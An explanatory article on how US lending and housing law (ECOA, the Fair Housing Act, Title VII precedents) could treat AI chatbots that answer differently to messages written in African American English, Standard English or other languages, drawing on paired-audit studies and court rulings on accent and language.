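# Dialect, wording and language in AI prompts: when unequal answers become unlawful discrimination

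## The legal question and its terms

People who make the same request to an AI system in different words, dialects or languages can get different answers. In US lending, housing and employment, such differences can be lawful, or they can be unlawful discrimination. Determining which requires both legal analysis and measurement.

Suppose two borrowers with the same income, debts and credit history ask the chatbot on a lender's website about refinancing a car loan. One writes, "My car loan is too high. How do I apply to refinance it?" The other writes, "My car loan too high. How I apply to refinance it?" The chatbot gives the first borrower a list of documents and a link to the application form. It doesn't reject the second borrower, but it responds with two paragraphs on the value of a household budget instead of explaining how to apply.

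### Dialect, writing style and language

The first borrower wrote in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools and offices expect. The second wrote in African American English (AAE), which some researchers call AAVE and whose speakers are mainly African American. Both are dialects, varieties of a language with their own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. In AAE, for example, a speaker can leave out "is" in "my car loan too high" but not at the end of "I know how high it is". "They be charging fees" means that they charge fees regularly, while "they charging fees" means that they are charging them now. Many of these features appear in writing, so a chatbot can respond to them without hearing a voice.

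Writing style includes formality, politeness, spelling and sentence length, which differ between people who share a dialect. One SAE speaker might write "Good afternoon, I would be grateful for some guidance" and another "hey how do i refi this". Changing the language is a larger step, because a borrower who writes in Spanish may be unable to write the same request in English, and the lender may not serve customers in Spanish.

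The three also differ in how closely they are linked to legally protected groups. AAE is strongly linked to race. Spanish is linked to national origin, though courts have disagreed about when language can serve as a proxy for it. A blunt or misspelled message isn't linked to any particular group. It might correlate with age, schooling or a first language other than English, but that would need evidence.

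A test can easily change dialect and style at once. If a researcher rewrites a message in AAE and also adds slang and misspellings, they cannot tell which change the model responded to. In the car loan example, only the grammar differs.

### Two Acts and their prohibited bases

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is one of two federal statutes that deal specifically with discrimination in lending. Congress passed it in 1974 to stop creditors from discriminating by sex or marital status, and extended it to race and other traits in 1976, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB took over the main responsibility for the Act from the Federal Reserve in 2011. Regulation B is the detailed rule that puts the Act into practice. ECOA applies to "any aspect of a credit transaction" and covers business loans as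 well as consumer ones.

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers the sale, rental and financing of homes, according to a summary by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026). A mortgage lender therefore has to obey both the Fair Housing Act and ECOA, while the lender in the car loan example has to obey only ECOA.

Each Act has its own list of prohibited bases, the traits on which a decision may not rest.

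| Prohibited basis | ECOA | Fair Housing Act |
|---|---|---|
| Race or color | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes |
| National origin | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes |
| Marital status | Yes | No |
| Age, if the person is old enough to make a contract | Yes | No |
| Income from public assistance | Yes | No |
| Good-faith use of rights under the Consumer Credit Protection Act | Yes | No |
| Familial status (chiefly, having children under 18) | No | Yes |
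| Disability | No | Yes |

Neither column lists dialect or language, so a lender that treats AAE messages worse does not violate either Act on that fact alone. The borrower has to connect the dialect to race, for instance by arguing that it served as a proxy, a neutral-looking feature that stands in for a prohibited basis.

Another difficulty is that ECOA protects an "applicant", and the borrower in the example has so far only asked a question. The Federal Reserve addressed this in 1975 by banning, in Regulation B, statements that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis, from applying. A federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2024. In 2026 the CFPB narrowed it to statements of an intent to discriminate, so it does not cover a chatbot that merely leaves out the application link. The same rule removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

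### Three kinds of proof

The standard account of how to prove lending discrimination is the *Policy Statement on Discrimination in Lending* (1994). Ten federal agencies, including the Justice Department, HUD, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), published it in the Federal Register in April 1994. The statement covers conduct well before any loan decision. A lender may not, because of a prohibited factor, give people different information about what credit is available or how to apply for it. The agencies also described three methods of proof that courts had recognised.

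Overt evidence, the simplest kind, is an openly discriminatory policy or statement by a lender or its staff. The agencies gave the example of a credit card with a limit of $750 for applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 for those over 30. A statement can be enough even if the lender never acts on it, as when a loan officer tells a customer, "We do not like to make home mortgages to Native Americans", but adds that the law requires the lender to make them. The investigator doesn't need to compare the customer with another applicant, because the policy or statement is itself proof of discrimination.

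Evidence this plain will be rare with chatbots. An instruction to steer Black customers away from applying would qualify. An instruction to give shorter answers to messages in AAE mentions a dialect but not a race, so the agency would still have to argue that the dialect stood in for race.

Comparative evidence of disparate treatment is the method closest to the car loan example. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a prohibited basis, openly or through a stand-in. The proof has three steps:

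1. The agency shows that the lender treated similar applicants differently, apparently on a prohibited basis.
2. The lender must explain the difference.
3. If the lender has no credible and legitimate explanation, the agency may infer discrimination. If the explanation is a pretext, the agency may find that the lender discriminated.

The agencies illustrated the third step with a bank that rejected a woman's application because of flaws in her credit report but accepted men with similar flaws. The bank said that a new loan officer had not known about its policy of helping applicants sort out such problems, but investigators found that the same officer had helped the men.

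FindLaw's *Recent Developments in Lending Discrimination Law* reports that several courts use a similar sequence in lending cases, adapted from the test in *McDonnell Douglas*, a Supreme Court employment case. The plaintiff first presents evidence that raises a suspicion of discrimination, the defendant gives a reason for its decision, and the plaintiff then tries to show that the reason is false. The burden of proving discrimination stays with the plaintiff throughout.

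Bank examiners' standard example of disparate treatment involves unequal help. A non-minority couple applies for a car loan, and the lender finds a court judgment against them in their credit report. The lender discusses it with them, learns that the court had vacated the judgment, and grants the loan. A minority couple applies for a similar loan, and their report also contains negative information, but the lender rejects them without discussing it. In a companion example, two minority borrowers ask about mortgages. The lender gives them forms for fixed-rate loans and no assistance, and they fail to qualify. When two similar non-minority borrowers make the same inquiry, the lender also tells them about adjustable-rate loans and helps them prepare an application it can accept.

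A lender has no duty to coach anyone, but the agencies wrote that if it does, it must do so in a nondiscriminatory way. They expected discrimination to be most likely among borderline applicants, where a lender has more discretion and a little help can decide whether someone qualifies. A chatbot that explains, suggests and encourages gives the same kind of help as a loan officer, and can give it just as unevenly.

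How well this method fits a chatbot depends on what counts as intent. The Federal Register statement required no showing of prejudice or of a conscious intention to discriminate "beyond the difference in treatment itself". The agencies explained that courts regard such treatment as intentional because no credible innocent reason accounts for it. The 2026 *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* describes the same kind of claim more strictly. It quotes the Supreme Court's requirement that plaintiffs establish "a discriminatory intent or motive".

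With a human loan officer, the two versions usually lead to the same result, since judges infer the motive from a bad excuse. The results can differ with a chatbot, because the lender may be able to say truthfully that nobody decided to give the second borrower less help and that the model simply reacted to the wording. That credibly explains how the difference arose, but it is much less clearly a legitimate reason for it. An examiner working from the 1994 wording would have grounds to reject the explanation, while a court that wanted evidence of motive might well accept it.

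Disparate impact needs no intent at all. The term means harm that falls more heavily on a protected group from a neutral practice that lacks sufficient justification. The agencies again described a sequence:

1. Someone shows with facts, usually statistics, that a practice the lender applies to everyone burdens a protected group disproportionately. It need not hurt every member of the group. The disparity does not prove a violation by itself.
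2. The lender must justify the practice by "business necessity". Cost and profitability can count, but the justification may not be hypothetical or speculative.
3. Even a justified practice can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect.

The agencies did not specify who must prove the alternative. The Supreme Court put that burden on the plaintiff in its 2015 *Inclusive Communities* decision, a Fair Housing Act case. The Court also held that a claim fails if the plaintiff cannot point to a policy that causes the disparity.

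One of the agencies' examples covers all the steps. A lender starts to assess applicants on gross income and counts taxed and untaxed income equally, although a dollar of untaxed income is worth more. This puts elderly and disabled applicants at a disadvantage because they are more likely to have untaxed income. The lender probably cannot show that it needs to count income this way. Even if it did, it could judge everyone's ability to pay just as well by using a formula to scale up untaxed income.

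For the chatbot, the practice would be the lender's use of one model, with the same settings, for all its customers. The plaintiff would have to show that the model's answers leave Black customers worse off. The lender would defend its choice of model, and the two sides would probably end up arguing about whether another model or set of instructions would work as well with a smaller gap. Disparate impact looks like the easier fit for software that nobody designed to discriminate, because motive would not matter, but federal agencies have been abandoning the theory.

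### Which agencies still apply the 1994 statement

An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to make disparate impact a low enforcement priority. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Fair Lending* (2025) that its examiners would stop looking for disparate impact but would still act on evidence of disparate treatment. The National Credit Union Administration also removed disparate impact from its examinations and its lending guide in August 2025, according to Reg Report's *'Disparate impact' being written out of NCUA exam, supervision processes* (2025).

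The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examiners' manual shows most clearly what survived. Its chapter *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2024) listed all three kinds of proof. The August 2025 edition, *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2025), lists two. It omits the pages on disparate impact but keeps the example of the couple with the vacated judgment and the line tracing the chapter to the 1994 statement. Another part of the manual, *Fair Lending* (2025), includes a checklist for examiners to assess whether lenders "more vigorously assist only certain inquirers or applicants". The second borrower's complaint falls under that item.

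The FTC will no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context, but it will still bring disparate-treatment claims under ECOA. The agency cites a Justice Department opinion of June 2026 that ECOA prohibits only intentional discrimination. HUD decided in September 2025 to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. In January 2026 HUD proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulation, and in August it still described this as a proposal. According to Alix's *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance*, written after the FDIC's change, the Federal Reserve had made no announcement like the OCC's or the FDIC's.

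So the agencies still officially use the first two kinds of proof, and most have stopped using the third. They may not use the first two often, however. Cooley's *OCC to Halt Fair Lending Exams* cites a Bloomberg Law report that the OCC had put off all its fair lending examinations until the end of January 2026.

None of these policies binds a court. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and they can still argue disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the statute allows such claims. The Court has never decided whether ECOA also allows them.

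### Four separate questions

Showing that the output differed requires comparing more than one pair of messages, because a chatbot can give two different answers to an identical question. Suppose a tester sends 100 pairs of messages, and in 24 of them only one message gets the application link. That 24% measures instability, the rate at which one case gets different outcomes under changes that should not matter, whichever group they favour.

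The instability rate does not show whether the differences follow a protected group. If 12 of the 24 pairs favoured SAE and 12 favoured AAE, the chatbot is unreliable, but its answers favour neither dialect overall. If 20 favoured SAE and 4 favoured AAE, instability is still 24%, but there is also a gap of 16 percentage points between the dialects. The Acts prohibit discrimination by race, not dialect, and many Black customers write to a lender in SAE, so the gap between racial groups would be smaller. If 30% of a lender's Black customers and 2% of its other customers wrote in AAE, a 16-point gap between the dialects would produce a gap of about 4.5 points between the two groups of customers.

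Whether a law covers an unequal answer depends on the transaction, on whether the person counts as an applicant, and on which kind of proof the court or agency accepts. A lender that uses software is still subject to the law. In the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), federal agencies took the position that existing legal authorities apply to automated systems as they do to other practices.

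Responsibility for a discriminatory reply could fall on up to three firms: the deployer that uses the chatbot with its customers, the vendor that sold it, and the developer that trained the underlying model. The agencies addressed a related question in 1994, when lenders asked whether they would be responsible for a single loan officer who discriminated despite good policies and without the lender's knowledge. The agencies replied that they would expect the lender to find the victims and compensate them. That question was simpler because the loan officer was the lender's own employee, whereas a chatbot may be another company's product.

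## Paired tests of human lenders and landlords

Researchers and fair-housing groups have used paired tests to measure unequal help from human landlords and lenders since the 1970s, and chatbot tests use the same method. Two people with the same finances and the same request approach the same landlord or lender. They differ in one trait, such as race, and the researcher compares how they are treated. A paired test done by letter or email is called a correspondence audit.

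Before paired tests, researchers had to work from the records of real renters and buyers. They controlled for age, education and other possible explanations, and suspected that any remaining difference reflected discrimination. Bavan (2007) points out in *Does Housing Discrimination Exist Based on the “Color” of an Individual’s Voice?* that nobody could tell how much of that difference was discrimination. HUD's first national study with paired tests, published in 1979, included more than 3,200 tests in 40 metropolitan areas. The department repeated the study in 1989 and 2000.

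### How a paired test works

For the 2000 study, researchers drew a random sample of newspaper advertisements each week and assigned a pair of testers to each. They gave both testers similar incomes, debts, jobs, education and family circumstances, so that they were equally qualified for the home. The testers visited the agent separately, asked about the advertised unit and wrote down what the agent told them.

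Good designs randomise which tester goes first, because the flat may be gone by the time the second one visits. The researcher then compares the results within each pair. An agent who is curt with everyone is curt with both testers, so differences between agents don't affect the comparison.

Researchers commonly count the results in two ways. The gross measure is the share of pairs in which the agent favoured the white tester. The net measure is that share minus the share in which the agent favoured the minority tester. In the chatbot example with 100 pairs, where 20 favoured SAE and 4 favoured AAE, the gross figure is 20% and the net figure is 16%. HUD treated the net measure as a lower bound on systematic discrimination and the gross measure as an upper bound, because the gross measure includes differences caused by chance events such as a busy afternoon. By the gross measure, agents favoured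 white renters over Black renters in 26.4% of tests in 1989 and 21.6% in 2000.

The net measure also has a weakness, because it cancels out real discrimination when some agents deliberately favour white testers and others deliberately favour Black testers. Calls to landlords around San Francisco showed that this is plausible.

### One caller, three dialects

The linguist John Baugh, who is Black, had arranged by phone to see several apartments, but the landlords turned him away when he arrived. He suspected that they had taken him for white on the phone, according to *Sounding Black* (MacNeal, Fiallo and colleagues). Baugh grew up in inner-city Philadelphia and Los Angeles and can speak African American English, Standard American English and Chicano English, a dialect spoken mainly by Mexican Americans. *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (Purnell,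 Idsardi and Baugh, 1999) describes the experiment in which he used all three.

Baugh phoned landlords who had advertised in newspapers in five places. He called each landlord once in each of three dialects, in random order and at least 30 minutes apart, giving a different name and return number each time. He began each call, "Hello, I'm calling about the apartment you have advertised in the paper." Worse treatment meant the landlord did not confirm an appointment to view the apartment.

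| Place | White share of population | AAE | Chicano English | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7% | 79.3% | 61.9% | 57.6% |
| Oakland | 32.5% | 72.0% | 58.3% | 68.7% |
| San Francisco | 53.6% | 63.5% | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| Palo Alto | 84.9% | 48.3% | 31.9% | 63.1% |
| Woodside | 94.7% | 28.7% | 21.8% | 70.1% |

The last three columns give the share of calls that led to an appointment. The rate for the SAE voice was about the same everywhere, while the rate for the AAE voice fell from 79% in East Palo Alto to 29% in Woodside. The AAE voice did better than the SAE voice in East Palo Alto and Oakland, so an average across the whole region would have hidden much of the pattern.

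The Woodside sample is small. Purnell and colleagues list 87 calls there, and the percentages fit 87 calls in each dialect, which would mean 61 appointments for SAE, 25 for AAE and 19 for Chicano English. A gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance, but the analysis is less convincing than the raw numbers. They compare each rate with 50%, as though an unbiased landlord would agree to half of all calls, and they do not report how many landlords refused one of Baugh's voices after accepting another.

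In a matched-guise experiment, one speaker performs every dialect, and researchers have since used this design to test language models. Using one speaker removes differences between callers, but Baugh knew the purpose of the study and might have exaggerated. To check, the team mixed recordings of his three voices with those of 20 other speakers and played them to 421 Stanford students. Roughly four in five or more matched each of his voices to the intended ethnic group. The voices were convincing, but the check could not establish that he was equally friendly in all three.

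Baugh's opening sentence contains no grammar specific to African American English, so landlords could respond only to his pronunciation. A chatbot that reads text would have received the same message all three times.

Bavan later looked for the same effect in HUD's data from 2000 and did not find it. Among testers who had to phone for an appointment, the estimated chance of getting one was about 97% for every racial and ethnic group. But HUD chose its testers by race, not by how they spoke, so many of the Black testers may have sounded much like the white ones. Bavan also dropped 206 cases because the records suggested that a tester had made an appointment and then failed to get one on the last call. Her result is evidence against a large penalty for Black callers in general, but it provides little evidence about callers who speak AAE.

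### Accent and grammar in Philadelphia

Massey and Lundy's *Use of black English and racial discrimination in urban housing markets*, another telephone study, comes closest to testing a text chatbot because it separated accent from grammar. In the spring of 1999, students in a University of Pennsylvania sociology class called rental agents using a script that gave every caller the same life history, income and housing needs. White students read it in middle-class SAE. Black students read it either in standard grammar with a Black accent or in what Massey and Lundy called Black English Vernacular, which combines that accent with AAE grammar.

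The class made 474 calls about 79 units, which works out at six calls a unit, one for each combination of speech and sex. Penn Today's *Speech patterns trigger housing discrimination* gives the share of callers whom an agent eventually offered an apartment to inspect:

| Speech | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White middle-class English | 76% | 60% |
| Standard grammar, Black accent | 63% | 57% |
| AAE grammar, Black accent | 44% | 38% |

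With the accent, results were 13 percentage points lower for men and 3 points lower for women. Adding AAE grammar lowered them by another 19 points for both sexes. Each figure rests on about 79 calls, so the 3-point difference could easily be chance, but the grammar penalty is large and appears for both men and women. Grammar would also carry over into writing, while an accent would not. Different students made the calls, so part of any gap could come from the callers themselves.

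Massey and Lundy counted other kinds of worse treatment besides refusals. Nearly half the calls first reached voicemail, and an agent could screen callers by not calling back. The students left at least three messages before giving up. They also recorded application fees and whether the agent raised credit as a possible problem without being asked. According to Penn Today's *University of Pennsylvania Study Finds Evidence Of Telephone-Based Discrimination in Housing Rentals*, agents brought up credit with 3% of white middle-class men, 10% of Black men and 23% of the women who spoke AAE. Those women's application fees also averaged $32 more than the white men's. An agent who warns one caller about credit and gives another a viewing time behaves much like the chatbot that offers a budgeting lesson instead of an application link.

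### Emails to mortgage loan originators

Researchers have tested lenders less than landlords. In the largest written test of lenders covered here, Hanson, Hawley and colleagues sent 10,362 emails to 5,181 mortgage loan originators in 2012 (*Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, 2016). Originators are licensed salespeople who advise customers and help them apply, but do not approve or reject loans.

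Each originator received two email enquiries, a week apart and in random order. One came from a sender whose name suggested he was Black (Jamal Washington or DaQuan Booker), and the other from a sender whose name suggested he was white (Brendan Nelson or Zachary Miller). Some emails gave a high credit score (700 to 750), some a low one (600 to 650) and some none. The researchers also shuffled greetings and phrases so that no originator would notice two identical messages. None of the emails used dialect, so the study measures reactions to race as signalled by a name.

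Worse treatment here could be silence, a slower or less helpful answer, or no follow-up. Originators replied to 68.3% of emails sent under white names and 65.7% of those sent under Black names. They sent at least one follow-up to 6.9% of the white clients and 5.2% of the Black clients. Both differences remained statistically significant after Hanson and colleagues corrected for having made 15 comparisons. Replies to Black clients also took about an hour longer on average, and graders who could not see the names slightly preferred the replies to white clients, but neither of these differences was significant after the correction.

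Among the 3,882 originators who heard from one client of each race, 694 answered only the white client and 624 answered only the Black client. So 34% treated the two enquiries differently, which shows that people also have the inconsistency called instability in chatbots. The group gap was 1.8 percentage points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Hanson and colleagues equate the effect of race with that of a credit score 71 points lower. They got this figure by comparing the 2.6-point racial gap in replies with the 3.7-point gap in replies between high and low credit scores, which were 100 points apart on average. The figure seems alarmingly large mostly because credit scores had a weak effect on who got a reply.

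The gap in reply rates was 4.8 percentage points among clients with low scores and 0.7 among those with high scores. That fits the agencies' expectation in 1994 that discrimination would be concentrated among borderline applicants. But among originators who had received two low-score enquiries, the net gap was about 2 points and could have been due to chance.

A much larger rental audit found a gap of similar size. The Real Deal's *Landlords more likely to ignore applicants of color* (2021) reports on a working paper that covered more than 25,000 interactions with 8,476 property managers in the 50 largest US cities. Renters with white-sounding names got a response 60% of the time, compared with 57% for those with Latino-sounding names.

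These studies do not establish that dialect matters far more than a name. The telephone gaps run to tens of points and the email gaps to two or three, but the studies differ in date, city, market and medium, and none varied both name and dialect.

### Class, hidden differences and the final loan

A landlord who ignores DaQuan Booker may be reacting to the social class his name suggests. AAE grammar raises the same problem, since Massey and Lundy themselves used it as a sign of a lower-class caller. Their results partly answer this objection, because men with standard grammar and a Black accent still did worse than white men. Voices also seem to indicate race more clearly than education. MacNeal and colleagues cite the economist Jeffrey Grogger, whose listeners correctly identified the race of 77% of Black speakers and 84% of white speakers from recordings but got education right less than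 half the time.

Names are an imperfect signal of race. In the mortgage experiment, Tyrone Washington got a slightly higher response rate than Zachary Miller, so a test that used only one name from each group could have found a gap in the wrong direction. Names can also suggest class, which is not a legally prohibited basis, so a landlord could offer class as the innocent explanation for a gap. The court would then have to decide whether the landlord was screening for class or using it as cover for race.

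*Detecting Discrimination*, by the economist James Heckman (1998), raises a more technical objection that applies even to perfectly matched testers. Employers and lenders often say yes only if an applicant's total strength clears a threshold. A researcher controls part of that strength (the income or credit score in the email) but not the rest. If the uncontrolled part has the same average in both groups but varies more among Black applicants, a test can find a gap even though everyone faces the same threshold.

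For example, suppose the bar is zero and the uncontrolled part averages zero for everyone, with a variance of 1 for white applicants and 2.25 for Black applicants, the values Heckman used in an illustration. If the researcher gives all testers a weak profile, one point below the bar, they need an uncontrolled part of at least 1 to pass. About 25% of Black testers and 16% of white testers pass. If the researcher gives them all a strong profile, one point above the bar, about 75% of Black testers and 84% of white testers pass. The same unbiased rule appears to favour Black applicants in the weak test and white applicants in the strong one. For the same reason, a test can also miss real discrimination.

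In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, Neumark developed a correction for cases where the characteristics researchers don't control vary more in one group than in the other. Researchers send profiles of varying quality and measure how strongly quality affects the replies in each group. A better profile shifts the odds less in the group with more uncontrolled variation, so researchers can use the replies to estimate how unequal the variation is. This works only if employers value the same qualification equally in both groups. Neumark applied the correction to a well-known résumé experiment, in which the callback rate was about 3 percentage points lower for Black applicants, and concluded that the simple comparison had understated discrimination.

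Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, re-examined the ten studies with enough information for the correction. The housing results held up after the correction, but just over half of the estimates in the labour-market studies fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. This is a practical reason to test lenders with strong, middling and weak profiles instead of just one.

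Neumark writes that, to his knowledge, the legal literature does not treat decisions based on assumed differences in variance as discriminatory. That seems doubtful, because a lender who uses race to guess how unpredictable an applicant is still uses race in the decision.

Heckman also argued that audits measure discrimination at the average firm, while the level of discrimination in a market depends on the firms people end up dealing with. If Black borrowers can find lenders who treat them well, unfair lenders elsewhere may do less harm than an audit suggests. This is a fair point about economic harm, but it is little help to an individual lender because the credit laws apply to each lender separately.

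The 1994 policy statement covers unequal information given before any application, so unequal help from a loan originator can break the law even if the borrower later gets a loan elsewhere. This answers most of the objection that these tests stop too early. The email experiment measured originators' replies rather than loans, so it cannot show how many Black borrowers lost a loan.

### Tests as evidence

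A paired test supplies the comparison that starts a disparate-treatment case. Courts have long accepted testers who give false names, and Purnell and colleagues cite decisions going back to 1973. Neumark notes that US courts also let organisations file discrimination claims based on their own audits.

According to Penn Today, Massey thought that scholarly studies could not serve as law-enforcement tools, but he hoped fair-housing advocates would copy his method. The mortgage experiment illustrates one of the problems. In it, 694 originators answered only the white client, but 624 did the opposite, so a single missed reply is almost no evidence that a particular originator discriminated. To build a case against one lender, an investigator has to test that lender repeatedly, which is slow and arouses suspicion with human staff but might take an afternoon with a chatbot.

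### Who can sue over a test

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury of their own. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a tester can have standing even if they never wanted the apartment. A Virginia fair-housing group had sent Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, to ask a company about apartments. The company told Coleman that it had none available and told Willis that it did.

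The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to tell "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. The Court read this as a right to truthful information. Coleman had standing because the company had lied to her, even if she had expected the lie and did not intend to rent. The company had told Willis the truth, so he could not sue on that ground. The group could sue if it proved that the company's conduct had impaired its counselling work and drained its resources. The Court was warier of that last ground for standing in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), where it called *Havens* an unusual case and held that an organisation cannot create standing just by spending money to oppose something.

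Coleman's claim depended on the wording of one clause about the availability of homes. The Act's section on mortgages also protects "any person" but has no such clause about false information, so a mortgage tester's claim is less certain.

Testers have an even harder time suing under ECOA, which makes creditors liable for damages only to an "aggrieved applicant" and defines an applicant as someone who applies for credit. A tester who only asks about refinancing does not qualify. Submitting an application with invented details is risky because knowingly making false statements to influence a federally insured bank's loan decision is a federal crime. Government agencies do not need to be applicants to sue. The Justice Department, for example, can sue over a pattern of discrimination and use tests as evidence.

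The easiest chatbot case is one where a landlord's chatbot tells a Black tester writing in AAE that nothing is available, but tells a tester writing in SAE about two vacancies. The Black tester has received the same kind of false information as Coleman, and it should not matter that it came from software. She would still have to prove that the chatbot gave the false answer because of race.

A white researcher who writes in AAE and gets the false answer has a less straightforward claim. The Act's phrase "because of race" doesn't specify whose race, so the researcher could argue that the chatbot responded to a race it had wrongly inferred. The claim looks weakest when an automated script sends a thousand messages and stores the answers. It is hard to name a person whom the landlord misinformed, and the organisation that ran the script would probably have to show some other injury.

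In the car loan example, a scripted session would almost certainly not give anyone standing to sue under ECOA, however unequal the results. A better plaintiff would be a real borrower who wanted to refinance, tried to apply through the chatbot and got the budgeting advice. That borrower could then use the thousand scripted messages as supporting evidence.

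## How courts have treated accent, dialect and language

A borrower who can sue still has to show that the chatbot's answer depended on race or national origin and not merely on wording. US courts have dealt with that problem mostly in employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Because Title VII, like the credit laws, does not mention language, judges have asked whether the speaker could have spoken differently, whether the way of speaking affected the task, and whether someone used it as a stand-in for a protected trait. The leading rulings concern workers and jurors, so applying them to a message typed to a lender takes some argument.

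### Accent and job performance

Manuel Fragante moved from the Philippines to Hawaii in 1981, aged 60, and applied for a clerk's job in Honolulu's motor vehicle licensing office. According to the trial ruling, *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 1987), most of his schooling had been in English. He came first among 721 people in a written test that covered word usage, grammar and spelling. Two officials then interviewed him and had trouble understanding his accent. One gave him 3 out of 10 for speech, and the other noted that he would be hard to understand over the telephone. The city hired two other applicants.

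Fragante lost at trial and again in the Ninth Circuit, in *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989). The appeal judges recognised that accent and national origin are often impossible to separate, and that "poor communication" is an easy excuse for an employer who does not want to hire Filipinos. They held that an employer may reject someone for an accent only when it "interferes materially with job performance", and they urged trial courts to take a "very searching look" at such claims. But the clerk's job involved dealing with 200 to 300 people a day, many of them angry. The judges concluded that the city had chosen two people who communicated better, and that Fragante had not shown this reason to be a pretext.

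The appeal judges' own review of Fragante's case was not very searching. Two expert witnesses had testified that Fragante was comprehensible. The trial judge had found that the interview had too few standards and that the rating sheet was inadequate, but considered these faults irrelevant, and the appeal judges agreed. Dimapasoc (2024), in *Presuming Disparate Treatment*, argues that courts still defer too readily to employers who say that an accent interferes with the work.

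Even a sincere interviewer can be biased. *Language on Trial* (King and Rickford, 2023) describes research by the linguist Donald Rubin in which listeners could find the same voice easier or harder to understand depending on whether they saw a white or an Asian face. *Assuming Accent* (Han, 2026) says people may assume an Asian American has a foreign accent before hearing them speak. Part of the accent an interviewer hears may therefore be a reaction to the applicant's appearance.

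Plaintiffs have done better when speech mattered less to the job. The Ninth Circuit cited a ruling in favour of a man with a Filipino accent who had lost a post supervising a dental laboratory, and another in favour of a woman with a Polish accent whose English was well above the American average. It also cited a ruling in favour of a hotel that had refused to move a Dominican chambermaid to the front desk because she could not make herself understood in English.

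### Workers who could have spoken English

Hector Garcia, an American of Mexican descent, sold lumber and hardware at a store in Brownsville, Texas. The store did not let its sales staff speak Spanish on the job, except to Spanish-speaking customers and during breaks. In June 1975 a colleague asked Garcia about an item a customer wanted, and he replied in Spanish that the store did not have it. An officer of the company overheard him, and the store fired him. It also blamed him for untidy displays and neglected stock.

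In *Garcia v. Gloor* (1980), the Fifth Circuit upheld Garcia's firing under his employer's English-only rule. The court assumed that speaking Spanish was a significant reason for the firing, but held that Title VII does not equate national origin with the language a person chooses to speak. Garcia was fully bilingual, so he could have obeyed the rule. An expert witness had testified that Spanish is to Mexican Americans what skin color is to others, but the court considered Garcia's use of Spanish a preference, even if it was closely tied to his identity.

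Garcia also argued disparate impact, since only Hispanic employees were likely to break the rule. The court answered that a rule has no disparate impact if the employee can easily follow it and breaks it by preference. It compared the language rule to a smoking ban at a firm where most smokers belong to one race. This reasoning is the weakest part of the opinion. Because the court treated the burden as voluntary, it never asked whether the store could justify the rule, and it would have upheld the rule even without a business reason.

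The ruling has limits, however. The judges wrote that for someone who speaks only one language, or has difficulty using any language other than the one spoken at home, language "might well be an immutable characteristic like skin color". They did not decide how to treat an employee who accidentally slips into a more familiar language. They also warned that an employer could use language as a "covert basis" for national-origin discrimination.

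The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, took a stricter view of English-only rules. Its 1980 guidelines told employers not to require English at all times unless the business needed it. The Ninth Circuit nonetheless sided with an employer in *Garcia v. Spun Steak* (1993), which involved a different Garcia. As the EEOC summarised it, the court found that the rule had no significant impact on bilingual workers because they could comply. A Texas magistrate judge reached the opposite result when a telephone company banned other languages even at lunch and on breaks. According to the EEOC's *Court Speaks*, the judge awarded more than $700,000 to 13 Hispanic employees, even though most were bilingual and could have complied.

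### Language as a stand-in for race

Dionisio Hernandez stood trial in Brooklyn for attempted murder. In US trials each side can reject some potential jurors without giving a reason, though not because of race. The prosecutor rejected two bilingual jurors and explained that their answers and demeanour made him doubt they would accept the official translation of Spanish testimony. The defence argued that any honest bilingual person would hesitate when asked whether they could accept the translation, so the prosecutor was in effect excluding people for speaking Spanish.

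In *Hernández v. New York* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction by a vote of six to three. Justice Kennedy's lead opinion, for four of the six, found the prosecutor's explanation for striking Latino jurors race-neutral. The explanation distinguished jurors who seemed likely to have trouble accepting the translation of Spanish testimony from jurors who did not, and either group could include Latinos and non-Latinos. The effect on Latinos did not make the reason racial, but the trial judge could treat that effect as evidence of the prosecutor's real motive. The judge had believed the prosecutor, who volunteered his reasons and said he did not know which jurors were Latino.

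Kennedy would have seen the case differently if the prosecutor had said that he did not want Spanish speakers. Kennedy wrote that for some ethnic groups and in some communities, proficiency in a language might need to be treated as "a surrogate for race". He also suggested that the court could have checked the prosecutor's motive by letting Spanish-speaking jurors tell the judge discreetly about any problem with the translation. If the prosecutor had still wanted them off the jury, he would have been less believable.

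Justice O'Connor, joined by Justice Scalia, supplied the other two votes on narrower grounds. She reasoned that a reason for rejecting a juror may be closely correlated with race without being based on race. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) cite both opinions in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, in arguing that an AI system could reproduce racial categories from correlated features without a court counting this as racial classification. *Hernández* interprets the Constitution, which binds government but not private lenders. However, judges ask much the same question about motive under the civil rights statutes.

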